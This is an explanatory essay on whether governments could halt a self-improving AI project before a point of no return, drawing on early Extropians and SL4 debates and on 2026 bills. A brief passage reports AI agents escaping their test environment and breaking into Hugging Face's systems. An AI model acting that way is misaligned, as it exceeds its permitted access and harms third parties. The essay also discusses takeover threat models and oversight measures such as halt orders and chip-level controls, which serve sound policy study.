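# Whether governments could stop a self-improving AI project in time

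## What it would mean to stop a self-improving AI project in time

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI helps build a better AI, which then does the same work better or faster. Some researchers expect the people who start such a process to lose control of it. The question is whether a government could stop the project, lawfully and in practice, before that happened. People have debated this since the 1990s, at first mainly on technology mailing lists. The debate began with two claims. The first was that the machine would be running before lawmakers understood it. The second was that even police who arrived in time would have no grounds to act, because building an AI is not a crime.

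Groups trying to build self-improving AI were hypothetical for years, but several companies now describe it as their business. Concern about losing control of it has also reached senior industry executives. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

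### The terms

Self-improvement, as the term is now used, covers more than a program rewriting its own code. The narrowest sense in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes any better code, model design or chip design that an AI produces for the next generation of AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes whole research operations, with AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres, so long as the gains of one cycle raise the capacity for the next. For example, a model might find a quicker way to multiply matrices, the operation that dominates training. Its developer can then train a successor sooner, and the successor may find further savings. If it finds none, the gains stop, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) still counts the episode as recursive self-improvement. An inspector visiting the laboratory after the first discovery could not easily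 tell whether more would follow.

"Seed AI" is the early-2000s name for a first program able to redesign itself to become more intelligent. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a proposal for building one, describes a program that starts out "dumber than human", redesigns itself, and uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. An ordinary compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may also become faster when it is run on its own source code. Unlike a seed AI, though, it gets no better at finding speed-ups, so a second pass gains nothing. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, requiring that the improvement expand the capacity to improve.

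The Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which people should no longer be able to predict events. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, illustrates this with science fiction, whose more careful writers found that their extrapolations kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". His mechanism comes from I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report that researchers disagree about whether this is possible and when it might happen.

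A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far greater ability within hours, days or weeks. Vinge cites a Greg Bear story in which the major changes take hours. A soft takeoff is the same rise spread over years or decades, more like the arrival of electricity. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects "fast takeoff" scenarios.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a plausible sustained rate for a recent AI chip, 10,000 chips would reach that threshold in about 29 days, and 100,000 chips in about three. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained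 model, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

The point of no return comes last. After it, no government action could restrain the system or its successors. Governments would probably pass it if someone posted a dangerous model's weights on a public website and thousands of people downloaded them. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that nobody knows how to recognise such a point in advance, and that governments may learn where it was only after passing it.

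### Four things "stop" can mean

A state can forbid a project before it begins. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would add criminal penalties and ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which supports a ban, acknowledges that no law can keep scientists from thinking about efficient algorithms in private, but argues that research would slow a great deal if it were illegal.

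A government can halt a training run by ordering the developer to end it or by cutting the power. In November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed that developers and cloud companies prepare for such orders, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

Once a model is on the market, the state can have it withdrawn. The model runs on the developer's own servers, so withdrawing it means cutting off users' access. The AI company Anthropic did this with two models in June 2026 after an order from the US Commerce Department (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). A state can also try to recover or delete every copy of the weights.

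People who say a government could or could not "stop" an AI project often mean different items on this list, and the options change as the project progresses.

| Stage of the project | Forbid it | Halt training | Withdraw the model | Delete every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | yes | nothing to halt yet | nothing to withdraw | nothing to delete |
| In training | too late for this model | yes | nothing to withdraw | perhaps, but hard to prove |
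| Trained and kept in-house | too late for this model | successors only | nothing to withdraw | perhaps, but hard to prove |
| Running for customers on the developer's servers | too late for this model | successors only | yes | perhaps, but hard to prove |
| Weights public or stolen | too late for this model | successors only | no, others run their own copies | effectively impossible |

Deletion looks weak even this early because copies exist before a model is finished. During training, developers spread many instances of the model over many chips and save checkpoints, and they may have their own reasons for keeping a copy. Barnett calls verifiably deleting weights an unsolved problem. If only a limited group has received the weights, he thinks authorities might still prevent further spread, but they would struggle to show that they had done so.

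The deadline for stopping most dangerous products is their release, but for a self-improving AI it may be the end of training. According to Barnett, training a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, while running it may take only a few. A model that can do AI research could therefore keep developing better methods on a small cluster inside the company after inspectors had shut down the large one. An order that only halted training would not stop that work.

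### The timing condition

A stop succeeds only if the state finishes it before the point of no return. Four things take time: detecting the project, understanding the danger, obtaining authority, and executing the stop. Their sum is the state's response time. Write the four as D, U, A and E, and write T for the time that remains when the clock starts:

D + U + A + E < T

In a hypothetical case, a state has 120 days left to stop a project. It needs 30 days to detect the project, 60 to understand what it can do, 90 to obtain authority and 5 to carry out the stop. The response time is 185 days, so the stop comes 65 days late.

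An instant raid would save 5 days. Instant detection would cut the total to 155 days, and instant understanding would cut it to 125, which is still five days late. Halving both detection and understanding would leave 140. Only getting authority faster could close the gap by itself. The other three steps take 95 days, so authority would have to arrive in under 25 days instead of 90. With these numbers, the state would do better to spend its effort on an emergency power that lets the executive act at once under an existing statute than on faster police.

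If a hard takeoff leaves ten days, the state in the example would notice too late to stop the project, even with an order already signed. Only a ban that had kept the project from starting would have helped. If a soft takeoff leaves ten years, 185 days is well within the limit, and a legislature could spend two years on a new statute. Much of the disagreement about slow governments is therefore about T. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects challenges to arrive far faster than human institutions are designed to handle, but anyone who rejects fast takeoff will find that much less pressing. Even with some doubt about T, there is reason to follow the recommendation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that governments start on legal safeguards and emergency response plans before a takeoff begins, since legal safeguards can take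 years to establish.

The sum of the four terms is a simplification. The true total is shorter when steps overlap, as when lawyers draft an order while engineers are still testing the model. The steps can also come in a different order. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, Perez reports, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Execution came before understanding. Authority took no time because a firm needs nobody's permission to defend its own servers, whereas a government ordering someone else to stop can rarely act so freely.

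A government can measure its own response time, for instance by running drills, but if Barnett is right about points of no return, it cannot measure T.

### Who the group might be

A few amateurs would be the hardest builders to find and, for now, the least able to do the work, since they do not have 10,000 GPUs. But Barnett cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. On a crude extrapolation, work that needs 10,000 chips today would need only one in about eight years at the slow end of that range, or in a little over two years at the fast end. Amateurs might also skip the training and start from weights that someone else has published.

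Today the most likely builder of a self-improving AI is a company with large data centres. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) names four young companies in the field (Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop) and adds that the major AI companies are thinking about it too. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic with a public warning that both "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Detecting a project at a company like this takes no time, but finding out what its newest model did last week may take a good deal, so most of the delay comes from working out what the project is doing.

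When the builder is a state, the authority to stop it is harder to establish. No domestic court can order a foreign government to end a programme, which leaves diplomacy, economic pressure or force. If the programme belongs to the government's own military, the government would have to order a stop to a project it is running itself. Detection is also harder, because states are unwilling to open military data centres and classified research to inspectors. Barnett thinks it helps that few people can push the frontier forward, because others might notice if a government secretly recruited many of them.

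### Whether the state may, can and should

A government's legal authority to stop a project is separate from its practical ability to do so, which depends on chips, files and people. It can have either one without the other. A judge could issue a valid order to destroy weights stored on thousands of private machines, but the order would be useless. An official could get a data centre's power cut within an hour by calling the power company, but might have no lawful ground for asking.

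Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, looked for this split in some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, which he had two language models from different laboratories code independently. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, the models found no instance of anyone stopping the system. Where someone could have stopped it but nobody did, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions by itself through software tools. A self-improving project is closer to an agentic system, which suggests that a good statute alone would not be enough. I would not conclude much more from these numbers, since incidents of harm come mostly from systems already in use and are weak evidence about halting a training run.

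A government with both the authority and the means to stop a project could still be wrong to use them. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* accepts that AI might someday justify emergency action by a governor, but calls for objective, verifiable findings first. A laboratory's internal warning would not be enough without independent scrutiny. This requirement is a reasonable guard against abuse, but meeting it takes time. In the invented case, a month of independent review would lengthen the time needed for understanding from 60 days to 90, and even a state that had its authority ready on the first day would finish five days late.

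## The first debate about the Singularity and the state, 1993 to 2005

Most of the people who first argued about whether a state could stop a self-improving AI hoped to see one built. They wrote largely on two mailing lists, Extropians and SL4. The Extropians list belonged to a movement that expected technology to free people from ageing and scarcity, and many of its members distrusted government. In September 1998 the list hosted an open two-week debate with Vinge, which the collection *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* introduces. Yudkowsky started SL4 in 2001 for readers who already took the Singularity seriously. Few of the writers on these lists knew much about law or policing, and they were often wrong about computers, but several of their proposals have since reached legislatures.

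### Someone else gets it first

Vinge's 1993 essay has a section on whether the Singularity can be avoided. He allowed that it might never come, for example if the brain turned out to be too powerful for computers to match. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had expected computer hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, while a minority suspected that it was still short by a factor of ten billion. But if the Singularity could happen, Vinge thought it would, even if every government in the world feared it. He recalled novels in which the law forbids thinking machines, but argued that in reality each advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

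This argument rests on rivalry, so it would hold even if legislators were quick and well informed. It is strong against a ban in one country when other countries could build the same thing, but weaker against a ban that all the capable countries enforce together. It also depends on there being a benefit to building the machine first. Vinge thought that human extinction was a possible outcome and that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined. A government that agreed with him would have little reason to race, although it might still fear a rival that did not agree.

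Vinge had a separate reason to doubt that a state could react. He expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers who caused it, and the human era to end perhaps a month or two later, or a day or two. If so, a government that began responding only after the event would have at most two months to understand the danger, work out what authority it had and act. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so the period he forecast has not yet ended.

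Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* treated governments as an obstacle that AI builders should prepare for. He thought a complete and enforceable ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He expected milder measures, such as cuts to government funding or rules requiring disclosure. He still wanted the project to be ready to oppose regulation, to move to Australia or China if American law became too inconvenient, and to evade the rules if necessary. He also saw a slight chance that visibly being ready to leave would persuade legislators that a ban would only drive the industry abroad.

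He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at molecular scale, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a superhuman AI had to arrive first. He therefore set a target of 2010, preferably 2005. On that view, a law that delayed AI would itself be dangerous, which explains why someone who worried about extinction would plan to get round the law.

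The threat to leave was most believable for a small project. After founding the Singularity Institute in July 2000, Yudkowsky thought a private team might need fewer resources than he had first supposed. A few programmers can move to another country in a week. A company with 100,000 chips in its data centres would find it harder to leave, although its researchers and model weights could still move. The willingness to relocate lasted well beyond the original plan. The New Atlantis quotes a later advocate, Anissimov, as writing, "If one country shuts us down, we go to another country." Yudkowsky, by contrast, went on to co-write *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose online companion supports a ban.

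### Relinquishment and the Turing Police

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that people should give up research into some technologies altogether. He called this relinquishment and applied it to robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Joy (2000) had thought of sentient robots as science fiction until he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil make a strong case that they were a near-term possibility. He was not confident that relinquishment would happen because, as Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin later noted in a message to SL4 (Hibbard (2003), in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*), he expected people to want the benefits too much.

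Kurzweil gave his fullest reply to Bill Joy in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that relinquishing technology on the scale Joy proposed would require a totalitarian state, deny people cures and wealth, and drive the work underground to the least responsible people. He accepted much narrower prohibitions, such as one on machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. He and Joy agreed on another narrow case in October 2005, when they wrote together in the *New York Times* against the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Neither had worked out how a government would recognise a similarly specific danger in AI research.

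The Extropians were already arguing about that. In October 2000 Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption, suggested that society might end up with "Turing Police", a name from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* for officers who keep AIs in check. Finney expected AI to develop too slowly to take anyone by surprise. He pointed out that researchers had often been over-optimistic, that software improved slowly, and that growth in computer speed might level off. He also reasoned that the climb to human level would be slow because people of ordinary intelligence had not worked out how to build an AI. He expected companies to sell each improvement as it came, so the public would have been arguing about intelligent machines for years before a superhuman one appeared.

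Brian Atkins, director of the Singularity Institute, argued in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* (2000) that if governments waited, they would be regulating something already in widespread use. He thought it extremely unlikely that the American government would outlaw a branch of software once it had become a huge market. He also could not see how the police would permit the research that led to better commercial programs while preventing the research that led to general intelligence. He asked whether the government was going to "watch every line of code that every hacker on the planet types in" in an age of strong encryption.

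In his question, Atkins assumed that the dangerous work would consist of writing code on a hacker's own computer. A frontier model also needs a large data centre, so inspectors can start by counting chips instead of watching programmers work. The other difficulty he raised still applies, because the same cluster can train a commercial product and run experiments on self-improvement, and officials who know where it is must still tell the two apart. Finney was largely right that AI would arrive through commercial products and amid much public debate, though that debate has not yet led to the policing he described.

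### A bill that might have outlawed the tools

The lists soon had a real bill to discuss, though it was meant to stop people copying films and music and had nothing to do with AI. The draft, sponsored by Senators Fritz Hollings and Ted Stevens, would have made it unlawful to manufacture, import or sell any interactive digital device that did not include certified security technology (*Text of Security Systems Standards and Certification Act*, 2001). In *Re: Singularity: can't happen here*, posted on 9 September 2001, the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross said he thought this would lead to computers that started only with digitally signed software, each layer checking the next, so that writing an unsigned driver would be a criminal offence. Anyone experimenting with AI on a machine of their own design might then have needed a certificate to run it.

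Yudkowsky responded that day that if developing such software became illegal, people would do it in a country that had not signed up to the ban, or through opaque distributed projects. Eugene Leitl, one of the most persistent sceptics on the list, doubted this. He saw little momentum behind such projects and thought the authorities would crush any that stayed on the fringe (Leitl 2001).

Other members put more faith in ordinary politics. Samantha Atkins (2001) wanted letters, marches, lawyers and test cases, preferably before the bill reached Congress, because she thought a state was easier to stop while people still had the right to organise. Leitl replied on 10 September that there was no political basis for this kind of activism. When another member insisted that only politics could work, he asked what they would do if they lost. Lorrey (2001) preferred to move 20,000 libertarians to a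 small state such as New Hampshire and perhaps secede. Russell Blackford (2001) asked for a neutral explanation of what the bill would do.

Greg Burch, vice-president of the Extropy Institute, probably made the best forecast in the thread. Burch (2001) thought the bill might well fail in a closely divided Congress if developers, civil-liberties groups and smaller software companies lobbied together. The Senate planned a hearing for 25 October 2001 but postponed it indefinitely because of public opposition, according to *Security Systems Standards and Certification Act (SSSCA)*, a page on the bill by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The committee eventually scheduled a hearing for 28 February 2002, and the proposal never became law. The case shows that a computing law can stall because the people it would burden have time to organise, even if no legislator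 is slow-witted. However, the bill would have affected every maker of personal computers, and a rule that covered only the largest machines might have met less resistance.

Ten days after Stross's message, and eight days after the attacks of 11 September, members of the list were arguing over John Clark's claim that there is "almost no way to stop the singularity." J. R. Molloy, himself an ardent supporter, warned against over-confidence. In Molloy (2001), *Protecting The Singularity*, he pointed out that hardly anyone had yet heard of the idea, and expected opposition, including religious terrorism, to grow as more people did. He asked what everyone else would want if even a technologist like Joy wanted to give up research.

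Michael Wiik disagreed with Clark. In *Re: TERRORISM: Is genocide the logical solution?*, Wiik (2001) wrote that the Singularity "could easily be made illegal". In the joke he used to illustrate this, a brilliant inventor takes his congressman a proven plan to end hunger, hatred and death, and a film-industry lobbyist in the office has him arrested because the plan resembles the plot of a forthcoming sequel. The police confiscate the inventor's computers and notes on copyright charges. The underlying point is fair, since officials who want to stop a project do not need a law that mentions AI if some other offence lets them take the machines. Clark did name something that might prevent the Singularity, but his example was a plague. Rees (2002), in *Re: What could stop the singularity?*, quotes him imagining a virus as deadly as Ebola and as contagious as a cold.

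Molloy returned to the law at the end of the year, predicting that American litigation would decide between Joy's relinquishment and continued work on AI. Stross replied on New Year's Day that Molloy was mistaking the United States for the whole world. In Stross (2002), *Re: some U.S. observations and notes*, he compared the American government's near-total ban on cloning and embryonic stem-cell research with the varied rules in Europe, and hoped that many jurisdictions would likewise reach different conclusions about AI. He most feared a multilateral agreement that would bind them all to common guidelines. Vinge had argued that rivalry between states would defeat national bans, and if so, a builder should worry about an agreement between states.

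### Convinced only when it is too late

In June 2002, Leitl proposed that governments slow down experiments in which an AI rapidly enhances itself, because he considered them potentially lethal to everyone. In *RE: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, Leitl (2002) wanted to restrict the most dangerous experiments first, while people became less vulnerable through uploading, the copying of human minds into computers. Michael Roy Ames (2002) called the idea "totally impractical" because there were millions of computers around the world.

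Leitl wanted to treat the enforcement of a ban as a separate question for later. Yudkowsky (2002) objected in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* that enforcement was "the crux of the entire issue". He thought that pressure to slow down would stop non-profit and university researchers before companies, companies before the military, and liberal democracies before rogue states, so the people still working would be the ones least inclined to caution.

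That conclusion depends on who is ahead. In 2002 nobody had a working design, so removing the careful researchers might well have left the field to careless ones. If a few companies in democratic countries hold most of the best hardware and expertise, slowing them slows the most advanced work, and others have to catch up before they benefit. Yudkowsky's worry about the military is harder to answer, because governments rarely write rules that bind their own secret programmes as tightly as they bind private firms.

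The longest exchange about governments that month was between Leitl and Rafal Smigrodzki, who had reluctantly sided with Yudkowsky. In *Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*, Smigrodzki (2002) asked Leitl what practical measures could halt research into superhuman AI. Leitl replied that he estimated the risk differently. He suggested making vendors liable for insecure systems, breaking up software monopolies, and developing ways to analyse network traffic and split networks into separate parts. In *RE: Fluffy bunnies and the FAI* (2002), Smigrodzki answered that most AI researchers meant to work locally, so network measures would slow only the spread of a superhuman AI, and by then it would be too late.

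He did not think governments were weak. Most people who said "information wants to be free", he wrote, had never seen a real dictator except on television. But he doubted that governments would act quickly and decisively enough. To succeed, he thought, they would need within about five years to form a world government, keep all advanced computers under surveillance and be willing to destroy dissenting nations by force. He thought they could do this but would not, because nothing would frighten them enough until a superhuman AI announced that they were no longer governments.

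In terms of the timing condition, Smigrodzki was saying that understanding the danger (U in the sum) would be complete only when T had already run out. The weak point in his argument is its assumption that nothing short of the catastrophe would convince anyone. An accident that did limited damage could alarm a government years earlier, if its officials interpreted it correctly.

Leitl (2002), in *RE: Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*, made a good argument that an AI project could be detected. He did not believe that a team could write an AI by hand, and expected builders to breed one by simulated evolution, which would take an enormous amount of hardware. He argued that running a large facility would reveal it, and that an AI project would be harder to hide than a cannabis farm. Watchers could also notice key researchers dropping out of sight. He compared the work to genetic engineering with dangerous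 pathogens, which needs trained experts, special premises and particular supplies, and which states already regulated heavily.

Smigrodzki raised two objections to Leitl's position. He predicted that by 2020 a desktop computer would match the hardware of a human brain, and people could download enough ready-made modules for ordinary religious fanatics to assemble a superhuman mind. He also thought that projects could hide elsewhere. Later that day, Leitl quoted Smigrodzki as saying that even a nuclear-weapons programme could go unnoticed in some autocratic states. The desktop prediction did not come true. Leitl was wrong about simulated evolution, which is not how companies build frontier models, but right that the work would need large and conspicuous facilities.

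Leitl conceded that if someone did start a self-enhancing AI capable of running away, "we're likely dead meat, anyway". His regulators therefore had to find the facility before it succeeded. He was relaxed about this only because he did not expect human-level AI for decades.

### One enforceable regulation

Hibbard offered the most detailed plan for state control, starting with a criticism of the Singularity Institute. In its guidelines on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals stay benevolent as its ability grows, the Institute predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". It relied instead on the likelihood that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers. Hibbard (2003) replied in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that wealthy organisations would choose the goals, not researchers, because the most powerful AIs would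 run on those organisations' $5 billion computers rather than a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Companies would build them for profit, and governments for political and military power. He argued that only a public movement, with a government agency to enforce its demands, could make such owners protect everyone else.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, thought the two sides' real disagreement was about speed. He wrote that regulation and careful peer review might matter in a soft takeoff but much less in a hard one, and his own forecast was an uncomfortable "semi-hard" takeoff. Hibbard agreed that timing mattered. His premise was that the first truly intelligent machines were decades away, and that the Singularity would come years or decades after them. He thought machines would first have to connect words with experience, as people connect "horse" with the sight, sound and smell of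 horses, and would then need long experience to acquire good judgement. Language models have since made a lot of progress by learning mostly from text, so at least part of that reasoning looks doubtful.

He admitted that worrying about regulation was pointless if events moved too fast for the public and the government to react, and his opponents could have agreed. But he was sure that people would regulate AI if they had time. In his view, science fiction had prepared the public to fear intelligent machines, frightened voters would stir up politicians, and politicians would no more allow unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. He therefore saw no need to regulate the research of 2003, since nothing then approached real intelligence.

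Hibbard also answered Yudkowsky's earlier argument that regulation would slow careful projects and let careless ones win. He argued that a project that refused to cooperate would be slowed too, because it would have to hide its computers, experts and network use. Whistle-blowers would make this secrecy difficult in a wealthy, open country. A cooperating project could draw on the resources of large companies and the government, perhaps in an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He found the prospect of unregulated countries "a disturbing problem" and could only hope that democracies would become more numerous and more cooperative in time.

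Yudkowsky was unimpressed and said that he had challenged every supporter of AI regulation to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", and that none had done so. The supporter also had to believe that the regulation would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if the government tried to enforce it. Hibbard answered three days later in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), but admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or policing.

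Hibbard's proposed rule covered any artifact that learned and could perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Such a machine could start with only one goal, human happiness. Experts on human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that N might be 10^15, which would leave out most ordinary computing but still cover anything much more intelligent than a person. Most weather models would fall outside the rule because they do not learn, and people could apply for exemptions for harmless learning programs above the limit. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

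He gave two ways of enforcing it. Under the strict one, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit, and the national academies of science and engineering would oversee the review of every design. To find illegal projects, officials would concentrate on chips and experts. Few factories make chips, even though chips are used everywhere. Every chip faster than N divided by M, where M is 1,000 or 10,000, would contain a circuit to detect when the chip was working on a single problem as part of a large cluster, and to shut it down unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. The state could also restrict these fast chips to inspected computing centres. Police would cultivate informers, since an ambitious project involves many people, and people take bribes and fall out with each other.

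The chip circuit was similar to the copy-protection hardware that had alarmed the Extropians in 2001. Hibbard opposed using that hardware to protect films, but thought "something very much like" it would work here.

Under his milder version, licensed private projects would run alongside the government's. Inspectors would sit inside the design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that the machine complied. International treaties would forbid the military use of learning machines above the limit, and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear programmes, would coordinate the rest. These controls would be needed only until a safe Singularity arrived, after which the AIs would handle enforcement.

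The choice of M involves a trade-off that he did not explain. With N at 10^15 and M at 1,000, only chips faster than 10^12 operations a second need the detection circuit. Someone could buy just over 1,000 chips slightly slower than that and pass the limit without triggering a circuit. Raising M to 10,000 would force the evader to collect ten times as many chips, which is easier to notice, but the state would have to put the circuit into chips as slow as 10^11 operations a second and would interfere with far more ordinary computers. Enforcement for chips below the cut-off depends on sales records and informers.

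Hibbard offered his own list of "wild cards" that could defeat the plan:

- A new technology, perhaps quantum computing, might let anyone with $100 million make devices capable of 10^30 operations a second.
- A project might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations a second, one ten-thousandth of his limit.
- Saddam Hussein might spend four lorry-loads of $100 bills on a million PlayStation 2 consoles and some gifted AI designers, and start an unsafe Singularity in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

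The last is sillier than the others but exposes the gap in the chip rule. Sony advertised about six billion operations a second for the console. By that figure, a million of them would together run at roughly six times the limit, but each would be far too slow to need a detection circuit. Hibbard had anticipated such objections, writing that no plan could meet every contingency. He added that if an AI grew quickly but didn't eliminate governments at once, they might react with something like a war.

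Ordinary progress in chips made his numbers out of date. In 2003 his example of a likely AI facility was Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer that filled a hall and ran at 4 × 10^13 operations a second. He thought chips would level off at around 10^12 operations a second. A recent AI chip sustains perhaps 400 times that, and three of them together pass the limit he meant for machines much more intelligent than people. His rule would now require a certificate, an exemption or a happiness goal from almost every AI start-up. He was much closer on the size of the leading projects, which do belong to wealthy organisations with very expensive computers.

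Limits on computing have returned, but the bill from Sanders and Casar uses a threshold based on total training compute, 10^25 operations, instead of Hibbard's measure, speed. A machine running at Hibbard's limit would take about 317 years to reach that threshold. Licences, inspectors inside companies and controls built into chips are also under discussion again, and in 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

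Hibbard came closer to meeting Yudkowsky's challenge on hardware than Yudkowsky had allowed anyone could, because an inspector can count chips and a court can decide whether a cluster had a certificate. The goal his rule required AIs to have was much weaker. An AI that learned to maximise what its detectors scored as happiness might find ways to produce smiles that had nothing to do with people being well off, and no expert witness in 2003 could have told a judge whether it would. Enforcing the hardware rules would have gained time, but the required goal might not have made the AI safe.

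### Who would get raided

Two and a half months later Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher on the Extropians list, turned from particular rules to the question of what would make a state act at all. In Sandberg (2003), *Re: Is this safe/prudent?*, he combined three yes-or-no assumptions: whether an AI could rapidly improve itself, whether the first such AI would be very hard to build, and whether its effects would be large. Partway through the message he changed the last assumption to whether people believed AI was powerful, because he reasoned that policy would follow that belief.

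| Scenario | Rapid self-improvement | First AI hard to build | Perceived power | What Sandberg's reasoning implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | small | slow progress, little pressure for control |
| 2 | no | no | large | great ability possible, but only through broad research |
| 3 | no | yes | small | progress needs a huge effort that few would fund |
| 4 | no | yes | large | progress needs a huge effort |
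| 5 | yes | no | small | small groups could succeed and nobody stops them |
| 6 | yes | no | large | small groups could succeed, so the state raids them |
| 7 | yes | yes | small | only large projects could succeed, with little control |
| 8 | yes | yes | large | large projects race, and amateurs seem harmless |

Scenario 6 would be the most dangerous for amateurs if policymakers came to believe it. In that scenario, which he took to be Yudkowsky's view, a seed AI was possible, fairly easy and very powerful. Policymakers would then see an amateur AI project much as they saw someone making biological weapons at home. "Expect marines kicking in doors," he wrote, less than two years after the 2001 attacks. Scenario 8 would be less dangerous for amateurs, because governments that believed it would worry mainly about each other's giant projects. They might set up one central project to get there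 first and keep competitors out, as some people then proposed for nanotechnology. But setting up a central authority takes time, and if a seed AI were in fact easy, someone might launch one in the meantime.

By his account, officials in 2003 either had not heard of powerful AI or thought it unlikely. There were no raids or giant state projects. He noted that this inaction might be a mistake if scenario 5 or 6 described the real technology, since the state would be leaving alone the people who could succeed.

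In Sandberg's explanation, a government's speed depends on whether it is convinced of a danger, not on any natural slowness. Once convinced, it can act brutally fast, but until then it will do nothing, even with years to spare. The same belief also affects builders, since someone who thinks a seed AI is easy to build and does not want the government to send in the marines has every reason to keep quiet. Sandberg suspected that people beyond the known developers were already working on seeds in their cellars, and wrote that he would be seriously worried if he believed a seed was easy to build. A public campaign to warn governments could therefore make them readier to act but also make the remaining projects harder to find.

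Official opinion has since moved towards scenario 8. Legislators have begun to write bills about superintelligence, and they expect large companies at publicly known addresses to build it. That could change if training compute requirements fall far enough for small groups to build it too. Officials who noticed would then hold the beliefs that Sandberg expected to lead to raids. By his reasoning, the groups they most wanted to find would already have stopped discussing their work publicly.

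## The case that governments would act too late

Smigrodzki expected governments to take fright only when it was too late to matter. Set out in full, an argument like his has three premises:

1. The interval between a clear danger sign and the point of no return will be short.
2. Officials will not recognise the danger before that sign appears.
3. Their procedures for stopping a project take longer than the interval.

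If all three premises are true, governments will fail, so a critic has to reject at least one. The second matters because officials who recognised the danger a year before the sign could start a slow procedure a year early, and a short interval would then hardly hinder them.

### A weekend in the laboratory

The most extreme version of the first premise comes from a short thought experiment by the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers. Kuipers (2006), in *What about the Singularity?*, supposes that his laboratory finishes a human-level AI around noon on a Friday. Everybody goes off to celebrate without shutting down the computers, and they come back around noon on Monday. If the AI thinks a million times as fast as a person, it has had this long to decide what to do next:

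72 hours × 1,000,000 = 72,000,000 hours, or about 8,200 years

By six o'clock on Friday evening the AI would already have had almost 700 years, so no police force could respond in time, whatever its powers.

The figure of a million comes from Kuipers's comparison of hardware speeds, which put electronics six to eight orders of magnitude above the brain and used the low end. He also acknowledged that the brain is far more parallel than any computer people could build. A computer that has to do one after another what the brain does all at once will lose much of its advantage, and the result depends heavily on how much it loses.

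| Speed of thought compared with a person | Subjective time in 72 hours |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 30 days |
| 100 times | 300 days |
| 1,000 times | 8 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 8,200 years |

The example also assumes that faster thinking is enough to improve an AI. But ideas have to be tested on real chips, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that large training runs can take three months or more. A three-month run would feel like nearly 250,000 years to a mind running a million times faster than ours, and only a thirtieth of it would be finished by the end of the weekend. If just 1 percent of research time is spent waiting for experiments that faster thinking can't speed up, even infinitely fast thinking would make research no more than 100 times faster, and the weekend would produce at most 300 days of progress. If waiting takes up 10 percent, the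 limit is 30 days.

Kuipers did not lose much sleep over his own example. He thought the AI would more than likely go insane from boredom.

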